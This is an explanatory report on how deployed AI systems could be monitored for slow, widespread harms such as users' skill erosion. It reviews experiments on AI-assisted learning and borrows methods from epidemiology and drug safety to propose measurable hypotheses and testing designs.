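# Monitoring deployed AI systems for slow, widespread harms such as skill erosion

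## What slow, widespread harms are and why ordinary monitoring misses them

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system and its effects after people have started to use it. Companies and regulators mostly use it to find faults such as wrong or dangerous answers, outages, and security breaches. Some harms would not show up as faults because they would build up slowly in users, too small in any one person to attract attention and large only when added up across a population. Loss of skill is the leading example. People who hand their problems to a chatbot may, over months or years, get worse at solving problems without one, and experiments have begun to test whether that happens.

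Most of the terms for studying slow, widespread harms come from medicine. Suppose a company releases a chatbot and its regular users become slightly worse, over two or three years, at working out problems alone. The *outcome* is what may have changed, in this case unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task with no AI available. The *exposure* is the amount, kind and timing of each person's contact with the chatbot, and the *dose* is that exposure as a number, such as messages per week. The *baseline* is the level of unaided performance before the exposure began. A *cohort* is a defined group of people whom researchers follow over time, such as everyone who opened an account in a given month. A *signal* is a pattern in the data that suggests a harm and warrants investigation but does not prove that the harm exists. If the users once had the skill and lost it through lack of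 practice, the harm is *skill erosion*, or deskilling.

### Incidents and gradual harms

Current monitoring relies heavily on the concept of an incident. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A chatbot telling someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine easily fits this definition. The case has a date, a transcript and a victim, and engineers can try to reproduce and fix the faulty answer.

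The gradual loss of a skill shows none of these signs. It has no moment of onset, since a user may delegate one more kind of task to the chatbot every few months. The user may not notice the loss, because the work goes as well as before or better with the chatbot, and occasions to do it alone become rare. The product also works as intended throughout. Every answer can be correct, and correct answers let the user skip the practice that would maintain the skill. Fixing bugs would therefore not help, and a more reliable chatbot might make the loss worse.

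Tests of the system itself are a poor guide to slow, widespread harms. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the long-term consequences of people using the system. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, measure first-order effects. Most score single question-and-answer pairs and involve no user whose abilities could change.

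In one hospital study, standard performance metrics improved while clinicians felt their skills declining. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) covers the first twelve months of routine use of an AI system that drafts radiation plans for cancer patients. Planning cycles became 15% shorter, the quality measures for the plans improved and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, clinicians began to make remarks such as "My intuition is rusting", and one experienced specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. The researchers call such changes asymptomatic, meaning that standard performance metrics do not detect them, and the clinicians' concerns were recorded only because the researchers were there. The evidence is qualitative, from 42 participants in 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud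 as they worked. It shows that clinicians perceived a loss of skill but does not measure how much worse they had become at planning unaided. The team also responded to the complaints by adding a feature that showed colleagues' reasoning on earlier decisions, so the study did not observe a full year of undisturbed use.

Incident databases could in principle record slow, widespread harms. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had more than 750 entries when its editors reviewed the difficulties of their work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that even famous cases can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the editors could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the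 harm to the families ended. The editors also index harms that emerge across thousands of people and are "potentially unobservable at the individual level", which they consider perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare. But every entry needs at least one outside report. Unlike the Dutch families, who knew that something had happened to them, a person whose problem-solving has slipped a little has nothing to report, so the database could list the harm only after somebody else had found it.

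Legal definitions can also leave out slow harms. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gradual loss of skill is not on the list. The Act defines a "post-market monitoring system" more broadly, as all the activities by which providers collect and review experience from use to spot any need for immediate correction. A provider could gather evidence on its users' skills as part of this monitoring, though nothing in the definition prompts it to.

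Incentives also affect which harms get monitored. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, observes that monitoring concentrates on acute harms, especially content about suicide and self-harm, and that the visibility and legal risk of these harms have shaped how developers treat them. Growing dependency, by contrast, appears only over many conversations. The paper is about psychological harm, but the same reasoning applies to skill erosion. A reviewer could read every message in a user's history and find each one harmless without learning what the user can still do alone.

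### Why a small average loss matters

Whether a harm nobody notices is worth much effort depends on the difference between risk to a person and risk to a population. A short calculation shows this difference.

Suppose that scores on some test of unaided problem-solving follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for how far scores spread around their average. Draw a line 2 SD below the old average and take it as the point where a person struggles with everyday problems. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Before any change, the share below the line is Φ(−2), about 2.3%. Now let everyone lose 0.1 SD. The line stays where it was, but it is now only 1.9 SD below the new average, so the share becomes Φ(−1.9), about 2.9%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 600,000 more people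 per 100 million. The person in the middle has meanwhile moved only to the 46th percentile of the old distribution, a change that he or she would be unlikely to feel. (The 0.1 SD is an illustration, not an estimate of what AI does.)

Environmental health researchers have used this argument for years. Weiss (2011), in *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*, used it against the US Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers had played down an effect of food colours on children's behaviour because its size, 0.18 SD, was "of rather low magnitude". Weiss asked what a similar shift would do to IQ scores, which have an average of 100 and an SD of 15. A fall of 3 points, or 0.2 SD, would raise the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3% to 3.6%. Among 76 million American children, that is 990,000 more below 70. Weiss used IQ to explain what an effect size means, not as evidence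 that food colours lower it.

The calculation assumes that everybody loses the same amount, which is unlikely for AI because people use it so differently. Suppose instead that nine people in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses a full SD. The average loss is still 0.1 SD, but the share below the line rises to about 3.6%, or some 1.4 million extra people per 100 million, more than twice the increase from a uniform loss. Anyone who monitors only the average can't tell these two cases apart and may underestimate the damage at the bottom.

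People who are each harmed only slightly can also account for much of the total damage. Bellinger (2011), in *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals*, estimated how many IQ points American children under six lost to various conditions. The 12.75 million children in the lower half of the range of blood lead levels lost about 0.37 points each, too little for a parent or teacher to notice, but about 4.7 million points in total. The 510,000 most exposed children lost 6.1 points each, or 3.1 million in total. Brain tumours, though devastating for a family, accounted for about 37,000 points because they are rare. Bellinger warned that these were rough estimates. The pooled studies behind his lead figures covered only blood levels of 2.4 micrograms per decilitre and above. Nearly half of the total loss comes from children below that level, for whom he had to assume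 that IQ falls with lead at the same rate. Any claim that tiny individual effects add up to large harm depends on evidence about low doses, and for AI that will mean evidence about light users.

### What current monitoring covers

The fullest recent survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) recorded what practitioners find difficult. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, for which they also took suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures total 216, but the document elsewhere mentions more than 250 participants.) Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by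 theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The survey summarizes expert opinion up to mid-2025 and does not test whether any monitoring method works.

The table gives NIST's question for each of the map's six categories. The last column, which is not from NIST, applies each question to the invented chatbot.

| Category | Guiding question | Likely reading while users slowly lose skill |
|---|---|---|
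| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Normal: answers stay accurate |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Normal: no outages |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Good ratings, perhaps rising use |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Normal: no attack |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Normal: no breach |
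| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | The loss belongs here, but metrics are lacking |

Human factors monitoring is the category closest to users. One workshop participant asked how to document how people change their behaviour because they use these systems. Rao and colleagues found that this category made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and they suggest that researchers may have neglected it. Under large-scale impacts, they list two gaps that bear directly on skill. The field has not settled how to measure benefits to people, and, drawing on Paeth and colleagues, they note that incident logs do not capture harms spread over thousands of people. One participant complained that monitoring seems to focus on incidents, which depend on news coverage.

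Participants also wanted to know how to approach monitoring "from a long-term temporal perspective" rather than an incident-driven one. Rao and colleagues record this as an open question, not a NIST recommendation, and do not answer it. Elsewhere they note that some measurements need long-term tracking, and they cite earlier work on AI agents for the claim that such tracking may be necessary to find "delayed and diffuse impacts". They list the cost and effort of this tracking among the barriers.

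To keep the task tractable, the document also explicitly limits its scope to practices that measure an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It leaves out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. This scope is reasonable for a document about systems, but it fits poorly with a category about human flourishing, and it covers only part of the chatbot example. Unaided performance is what a person can do without the system, so measuring the system will not capture it, however long the measurement goes on.

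### Two families of methods from drug safety

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may already exist in other fields under other names. Medicine is the obvious place to look, because many side effects become apparent only after a drug is in wide use. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a review for junior researchers, describes two fields that developed in response. Pharmacovigilance collects evidence, including reports of suspected side effects, and searches it for signals. Pharmacoepidemiology, the broader field, studies how drugs are associated with health outcomes in whole populations, often using large healthcare databases. Its cohort studies follow people with different exposures and compare their outcomes.

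Signal detection and cohort studies do different jobs. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre screens the World Health Organization's global database of side-effect reports. Its *What is a signal?* describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis" that, together with data and arguments, justifies further assessment. Signal detection is quick and can turn up harms that nobody thought to look for. But it needs somebody to suspect a problem, and voluntary reports don't include a count of everyone exposed, as *Signal Detection of Depression and Suicidality Associated with Finasteride and Dutasteride* acknowledges of its own data. Cohort studies are slow and expensive, but they don't depend on the user noticing anything, which is a considerable advantage when people may not feel the loss.

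Proposals to apply this apparatus to AI have started to appear. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring with a separate baseline for each age group, because a single overall baseline hides changes within groups. In its example, longer chatbot sessions might mean healthy engagement in adults but dependency in adolescents. It lists skill displacement among the accumulating harms that such monitoring could catch. Session lengths alone would not show skill loss, however, so the system would also need to measure how well people perform without AI.

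The borrowing is difficult because vaccination and AI use are different kinds of exposure. A vaccination is a *discrete exposure*, meaning that it happens on a known date. *Risk of new-onset seizures following immunization against COVID-19*, a Korean study, could therefore observe people for 240 days from the first dose, treat the 28 days after each dose as the period of possible risk, and compare seizures in those periods with seizures in the same person's remaining days. Comparing people with themselves largely removes the effect of fixed traits such as sex and genes. Daily use of a chatbot is a *continuous exposure*, which goes on over time and varies in amount. Neither the use nor the loss of skill has a specific date from which to count 28 days, and once use has become a habit there may be few unexposed days left to compare. Even within medicine, *Core Concepts*, a guide to designs of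 this type, cautions that long-term medication needs special consideration. Blood lead is a closer comparison for AI use than vaccination is. Almost everyone has some lead in their blood and the amounts differ, so it is more useful to measure how much the outcome changes with each additional unit of dose.

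## Deciding which loss of skill to look for

Researchers who study lead can measure its effect on IQ, but those who study AI use have no agreed outcome to measure. The worry that chatbots make people worse at thinking is too vague to test, because one person can get worse at some kinds of thinking and better at others. A testable hypothesis names a skill, the people who might lose it, the kind of AI use that might cause the loss, how long the loss would take to develop, and the smallest loss that would matter. Experiments so far help a good deal with choosing the skill, the people and the kind of use, but much less with the length of time.

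### Different losses behind the same bad score

Suppose a programmer uses an AI assistant every day for a year and then does badly on a test of debugging (finding and fixing faults in code) without it. One explanation is skill erosion, meaning the programmer used to be able to find and fix such faults and no longer can. Showing this requires a measurement of the programmer's debugging skill from before that year.

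Alternatively, the programmer may never have learned to debug, because the AI did the work that would have taught them how. This is *failure to acquire a skill*, and a before-and-after comparison can miss it because a beginner's score may well rise during the year, only more slowly than it would have without AI. The useful comparison is with beginners at the same stage who learned with little help from AI.

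A programmer whose skill is intact can still score badly on a test because they give up sooner. After months of instant answers from an AI system, they might quit after five minutes on a bug that takes ten to find. A test that records only right and wrong answers can't distinguish this from lost skill, but also recording skipped questions and time spent can help.

Some losses are also harmless to the person. *Cognitive offloading* means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task, as people do with shopping lists and calculators. A programmer who forgets the exact syntax for opening a file, because the AI always supplies it, has lost something measurable but may never miss it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, left code-writing questions out of their test partly because a quick search can correct a syntax error. A loss matters if the person needs the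 skill when AI is unavailable or wrong, or needs it to learn something else. For example, a calculator can handle fractions, but a child who has not mastered them will struggle with algebra.

The right response to a bad result depends on these distinctions. Regular practice might restore an eroded skill, but a beginner who never learned it needs teaching, and a person who gives up too soon may need neither.

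### What the experiments measured

Three teams have run similar experiments. Each team randomly assigned people to practise with or without AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Everyone then worked without AI, and the researchers compared the groups' scores.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In two of them, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems. The AI group had a sidebar chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5. It already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with five practice questions and three test questions. People could skip any question, and their pay did not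 depend on correct answers. The session took about 15 minutes.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. A third set of classes had a tutor version of the chatbot, which had teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with the textbook, and 127% higher with the tutor.

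As part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a software library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, code reading and concepts.

| Task | People analysed | Score without AI, after practice with AI | Score without AI, control group | Difference in SD |
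|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | −0.45 |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.20 |
| Reading, experiment 3 | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | 0.27 | 0.32 | About −0.2 |
| School mathematics, hint-giving tutor | Same study | 0.32 | 0.32 | About 0 |
| New programming library | 52 | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |

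(An earlier summary by Liu and colleagues gives 0.73 for the control group in experiment 1. The SD figures for school mathematics come from dividing the reported differences by the control group's SD. The drop of 0.054 on the exam is also the 17% fall that news reports usually quote. The programmers' percentages are from Anthropic's own summary; the paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.)

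Readers have good reason to distrust the larger numbers in the last column. In the first fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying. The rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were stronger. In experiment 2, the researchers used a short AI-free pretest instead. Both groups then lost about 12% of their members, and the difference between the groups shrank to 0.20 SD.

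The programming study has a different weakness, its small sample. With 26 people in each group, a study has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.8 SD or larger. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Shen and Tamkin's final pilot, with 20 people, showed a gap of 1.7 SD, and their main study showed less than half of that. The best-supported estimate of the loss of skill immediately after AI-assisted practice is therefore about 0.2 SD, the result in both of the larger and better-balanced comparisons. The reading result is higher, but its margin of error runs from 0.11 to 0.73.

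None of these experiments shows skill erosion. Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions. In that time, the control group attempted about a dozen problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group copied answers, so some of the gap is probably due to practice that the AI group missed. The Turkish students were consolidating recent lessons and the programmers were learning something new, so both of those studies are about failure to acquire a skill.

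Liu and colleagues also found signs of reduced persistence. The AI group skipped more test problems than the controls in experiment 1 (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%). The difference in experiment 2, 10% against 7%, could easily be chance. Skipped problems count as wrong answers, so the solve rates reflect both persistence and skill. In experiment 1 the AI group attempted 80% of the problems and solved 57%, or about 71% of those it attempted, compared with 83% for the controls. Leaving out skipped problems therefore cuts the gap between the groups from 17 points to 12. This separates skill from persistence only approximately, since people probably skip the problems they would have got wrong. The school experiment also suggests that low effort doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because scores fell even though the exams counted towards students' grades.

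### Which kind of use to suspect

The clearest evidence about kinds of use comes from the Turkish school, where classes were randomly assigned their chatbots. The ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, while the tutor, built on the same model, left them almost unchanged. The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether its wrong answers had misled students. Most of its mistakes were errors of logic, and students did no worse on an exam problem when the chatbot was more prone to such errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

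The other experiments suggest the same thing, though the evidence is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' experiment 2, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. Among the programmers, the twelve who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked about concepts or for explanations, averaged 65% or more, about as well as people with no assistant.

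But these people chose how to use the AI, and their choice may reflect existing differences between them. Experiment 2 makes this likely. The 12% who had a chatbot but reported not using it solved 0.89 of the test problems, compared with 0.77 for the controls. Both groups had worked alone, so having a chatbot and ignoring it can hardly explain the gap. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though the easy pretest showed no significant difference. Similarly, people who ask for answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start.

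Ease of access also affects how much people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, tested people without AI before and after a phase in which some could request its help. People requested help more often when it was easier to get, and those who requested it did worse once it was unavailable. A hypothesis about use should specify what people hand over to the AI as well as how often they use it, because two people who send the same number of messages may get very different amounts of practice.

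### Evidence against a general decline

The largest body of contrary evidence concerns older technology. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50, with an average age of about 69. It tested the idea of "digital dementia", that a lifetime of digital technology damages the mind, and found the opposite association. People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not, and their rate of cognitive decline over time was 26% lower. The association remained after adjustment for income, education, health and similar factors.

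This is strong evidence against the broad claim that relying on digital tools ruins people's minds, but we can learn little from it about any particular skill. The outcomes were dementia diagnoses and cognitive tests, and a person can stay mentally healthy while getting worse at debugging. The direction of causation is also uncertain. People in the early stages of dementia may stop using computers because computers have become difficult for them, which would make computer use look protective. In a later research brief, Benge and Scullin (2026) list the study features they tested, including whether a study followed people over time and whether it accounted for social support. Such checks reduce confounding, in which something that affects both exposure and outcome distorts the association between them, but they can't eliminate it in observational data.

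Calculators are a closer parallel, since they took over a skill that schools were trying to teach. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. By contrast, habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. Margondai and colleagues suggest that AI might differ from earlier tools because it composes answers as well as storing information and calculating, but they describe this as a hypothesis with limited support.

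AI can also help people learn. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI reports a randomized trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems by asking questions and checking their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience, using either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into study time. These are early results from the company that sells the product. They suggest that an AI designed to teach can help students learn, but the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what happens to students who use it for answers. OpenAI says the important question is whether the gains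 last, and it is studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months.

Few other studies can settle the matter. Stanford researchers keep a repository of papers on AI in schools. In October 2025, the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* identified 20 high-quality causal studies among the more than 800 papers then in the repository. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that the repository had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. They describe the findings of the 20 causal studies as mixed for students' own use of AI and more promising for educators' use. Mixed findings are unsurprising if the effect depends on the kind of use, as it did in the Turkish school, and they give little support to a hypothesis about AI use in general.

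### From minutes in a laboratory to years of use

Most of the effect in the experiments must either wear off or level out. If each session permanently lowered a person's skill by 0.2 SD, one session each working day would lower it by 50 SD over a year of 250 sessions, and almost nobody is even 4 SD from the average on anything. Monitoring needs to find out whether some small part remains. For illustration, if 1% of each session's effect were permanent and added up, the yearly loss would be 0.5 SD, a very large harm. If 0.1% remained, it would be 0.05 SD, which only a very large study could detect. No experiment described above can distinguish the two cases, because all of them tested people soon after they had used AI. Even in the Turkish school, which held four sessions, each exam covered what students had practised that same day.

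Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could build up over time. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may change how long they expect tasks to take. Working without AI then feels slower and harder, so they turn to it more often, which shifts their expectations further. People who never work through a difficulty may also fail to learn what they are capable of. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. It is equally possible that people get used to switching between aided and unaided work and that the effect fades with experience.

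Longer studies give some idea of what to look for, though their methods are weaker. In the early months of the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues, staff changed how they worked while the quality of treatment plans held up. One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out how to deliver the radiation, had previously made three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. From about the sixth month, staff began to describe a loss of ability. By the ninth, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers call these lasting losses chronic harms. Finally, clinicians worried that they were turning into mere supervisors of the AI.

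The sequence is a good hypothesis but poor evidence of timing. The researchers built it partly from participants' drawings, which they and the participants arranged into a single story, so it does not show that any one clinician went through all the stages. The only test of unaided planning was an informal workshop exercise with a couple of dosimetrists, who took longer than they used to. Clinicians also did not all decline in the same way, and one made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. The most useful detail for monitoring is that behaviour changed first, so a hospital could count how many alternatives its staff consider long before anyone's skill has measurably fallen.

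*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice records typical of AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer programmers who had reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with *better* performance where AI was not available. The paper's explanation is that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to supplement practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. The study is observational, and Codeforces does not supervise its contests, so some of the scores used to measure skill may include help from AI. Still, the difference between groups is a reason not to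 rely on an average across all users.

Pooling many studies can't fill the gap either. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. That is weak evidence that duration doesn't matter, and university courses are short compared with a working life. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the gap persists because experiments can't measure learning at the scale on which people use AI, and companies' usage records have that scale but don't show whether anyone is learning. Field evidence that already skilled people lose their skills comes mainly from one disputed study of doctors performing colonoscopies.

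### A completed hypothesis

A hypothesis for monitoring programmers might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative choices, and none of the studies above has tested it.

*Over 12 months, professional programmers with at least three years' experience will lose at least 0.1 SD on an AI-free debugging test for every additional 25 percentage points of debugging work that they hand over entirely to AI, compared with similar programmers who hand over less.*

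The team chose debugging because people have to catch the faults that AI leaves in code, and because debugging questions showed the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. They suggest that people without AI did better because they ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. AI systems may become reliable enough at finding their own faults that losing this skill would be harmless offloading for most programmers. The team should then pick a different skill.

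The hypothesis covers only experienced programmers because erosion requires a skill to lose. Beginners need a separate hypothesis: that those who delegate more learn to debug more slowly than others who started at the same level. If a team averaged both groups together, beginners' improvement could hide a decline among experienced programmers.

The dose is the share of debugging that a programmer hands over entirely to the AI. It excludes cases where the programmer asks the AI to explain an error and then fixes it personally. This distinction follows the experimental evidence, in which people who asked for answers did worse than people who asked for explanations. A count of messages or hours would be a poor substitute because it would miss this distinction.

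Twelve months is a guess based on the hospital study, where complaints of lost ability began at about six months. Tests at the start, at six months and at the end would show whether a loss was still growing. Programmers should take each test at the start of a day, before using any AI, so that the short-lived effect that Liu and colleagues found is not mistaken for erosion. Somebody also has to supervise the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

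The threshold is 0.1 SD, the loss from the earlier calculation. Few individuals would notice a loss that small, but it matters across a population. Programmers would lose that much on average if they handed over another quarter of their debugging. A median programmer who went from handing over none of their debugging to all of it would lose 0.4 SD and fall to about the 34th percentile. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 SD.

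A team should also write down in advance what would count against the hypothesis. If light and heavy delegators change by the same amount, or the results rule out a loss as large as 0.1 SD, the hypothesis is wrong. If heavy delegators skip more problems but do as well as before when the team pays them for correct answers, they have lost persistence rather than skill.

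## Measuring what people can do without AI

To test the debugging hypothesis, an employer would have to take AI away from its programmers three times in a year, which would be expensive and probably unpopular. Most employers would rather track the quality of the code their programmers already produce. But programmers write that code with AI, so its quality can improve even as their own skills decline.

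Suppose an AI system gets a share *a* of its tasks right, and the programmer catches and fixes a share *c* of its failures without spoiling anything that was correct. The share of finished work that is correct is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. With *a* at 90% and *c* at 60%, it is 96%. If next year's AI gets 96% right and the programmer catches only 20% of its failures, the finished work is 96.8% correct. Quality has risen slightly, although the programmer now catches a third as large a share of the failures as before. (These figures are invented.)

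Studies of students often measure work done with AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which access to ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 students on a university assignment. That result doesn't show what they could have done alone. The AI Hub for Education reviewed studies in schools and found clear gains while students had AI and mixed effects once they worked without it.

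Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured how well students wrote with AI and how well they wrote later without it. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which computer labs could use AI. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector flagged far more of their text as AI-written, so the higher ratings could reflect the students' learning or the chatbot's prose. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI. The AI group still did better, by 0.24 SD, which is good evidence that AI helped these students learn. Students who had mostly made the AI write for them were an exception. Their first essays were also rated higher than the control group's, but their unaided essays were not. They made up only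 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, so this result is only suggestive.

### Four ways to observe unaided performance

The most direct method is a supervised test. More than 400 American colleges use ALEKS PPL, a mathematics test that places new students in courses, and some students take it under supervision at a campus testing centre. Scores are easy to compare because everyone faces the same kind of task. But test tasks are short and tidy, and a programmer who can find a fault in thirty lines of code may not be able to find one in a system of a million lines.

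Complex work such as essays or designs is also hard to mark consistently. RM Compare's *Who Gets to Define “Learning” in an AI World?* (2026) recommends comparative judgement, a service RM Compare sells, in which experts repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work until a stable ranking emerges. Ranking only this year's work can't show whether everyone has declined, so judges would need to compare this year's work with work from earlier years, without knowing which year each piece is from.

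Employers could instead ask staff to do a small share of their ordinary work without AI. This measures skill on tasks that have real consequences. The employer should choose the tasks at random, since staff would probably volunteer the easy ones, and should include many of them, because real jobs vary in difficulty. A second person should check any work that could hurt a patient or client. Regular AI-free work also gives staff practice, so too much of it would slow the loss that the employer is trying to measure. None of the studies described so far has used random AI-free tasks, though ALEKS PPL does something similar with its questions. It adapts most of them to the student but assigns about one in 30 independently of that process, which gives researchers a fair sample with little disruption.

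A delayed retest measures how much people retain. On Contractor and Reyes' knowledge tests, taken without AI, the AI group led by 7.2 percentage points immediately after studying and by 3.9 points a week later. An immediate test alone would have overstated the benefit. Longer delays are still rare. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials in English schools for 2027. One will include an unaided test one to two weeks after a revision session, and another will test retention after about three weeks. Even three weeks is short compared with the months over which skill erosion might develop.

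Chat logs are the cheapest source and cover the most people, but they give only indirect evidence of what people can do without AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied automatic classifiers to 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that the user was trying to learn something in 70% of them. The classifiers label what the person wants to learn and how Claude teaches it, but not whether the person can do it afterwards. For example, a user who stops asking for explanations may have mastered the subject or given up on understanding it.

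Logs become more useful when researchers link them to a test. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) sorted participants into five patterns of behaviour, including correcting the AI's errors and trying a problem before asking for help. It then gave them a 20-minute exam with the chatbot disabled.

### Keeping a test comparable for years

If programmers score lower this year than last, the questions may have been harder. Test designers deal with this by repeating some questions, known as *anchor questions*, every year. Suppose scores fall by 2 points on the anchor questions and by 8 on the new ones. The best estimate of the decline in skill is 2 points, and the other 6 probably reflect harder questions.

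Anchor questions work only while they stay secret and relevant. People may paste them into chatbots or post them online, and a question about an obsolete tool gets harder each year as fewer people use the tool. Designers therefore look for anchors whose difficulty has changed relative to the others, and often drop them. But if AI has taken over one type of debugging, questions about it will get harder relative to the others because people have become worse at it, and dropping them could hide that loss of skill. Designers should find out why an anchor's difficulty has changed before discarding it.

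*Equivalent forms* are versions of a test with different questions but the same content and difficulty. Difficulty is hard to match by eye, so it helps to randomize who gets which form first. Contractor and Reyes wrote two essay prompts for each topic and gave each student one at random in the first session and the other in the second. On their knowledge tests, the control group averaged 56.3% on the first and 50.0% on the second a week later, which could mean that students forgot material or that the second test was harder. Comparing the two groups is safer because both took the same tests.

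People also get better at a test by taking it. FutureEd describes an experiment with fractions in which students could pass a mastery check by guessing or through repeated exposure, without learning the skill. In a study of erosion, a gain of 0.1 SD from familiarity would hide a loss of 0.1 SD. One remedy is to hold back a random part of the group at the start and test some of them for the first time in each later round. The difference in average scores between newcomers and repeat takers then estimates the practice effect.

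Low motivation causes the opposite error, an apparent loss of skill. Students have reason to try hard on ALEKS PPL because a poor result can delay their degree. Contractor and Reyes tied payment to performance. A voluntary test at work has neither incentive. Very fast wrong answers are a warning sign of low effort, as are skipped questions, which Liu and colleagues counted.

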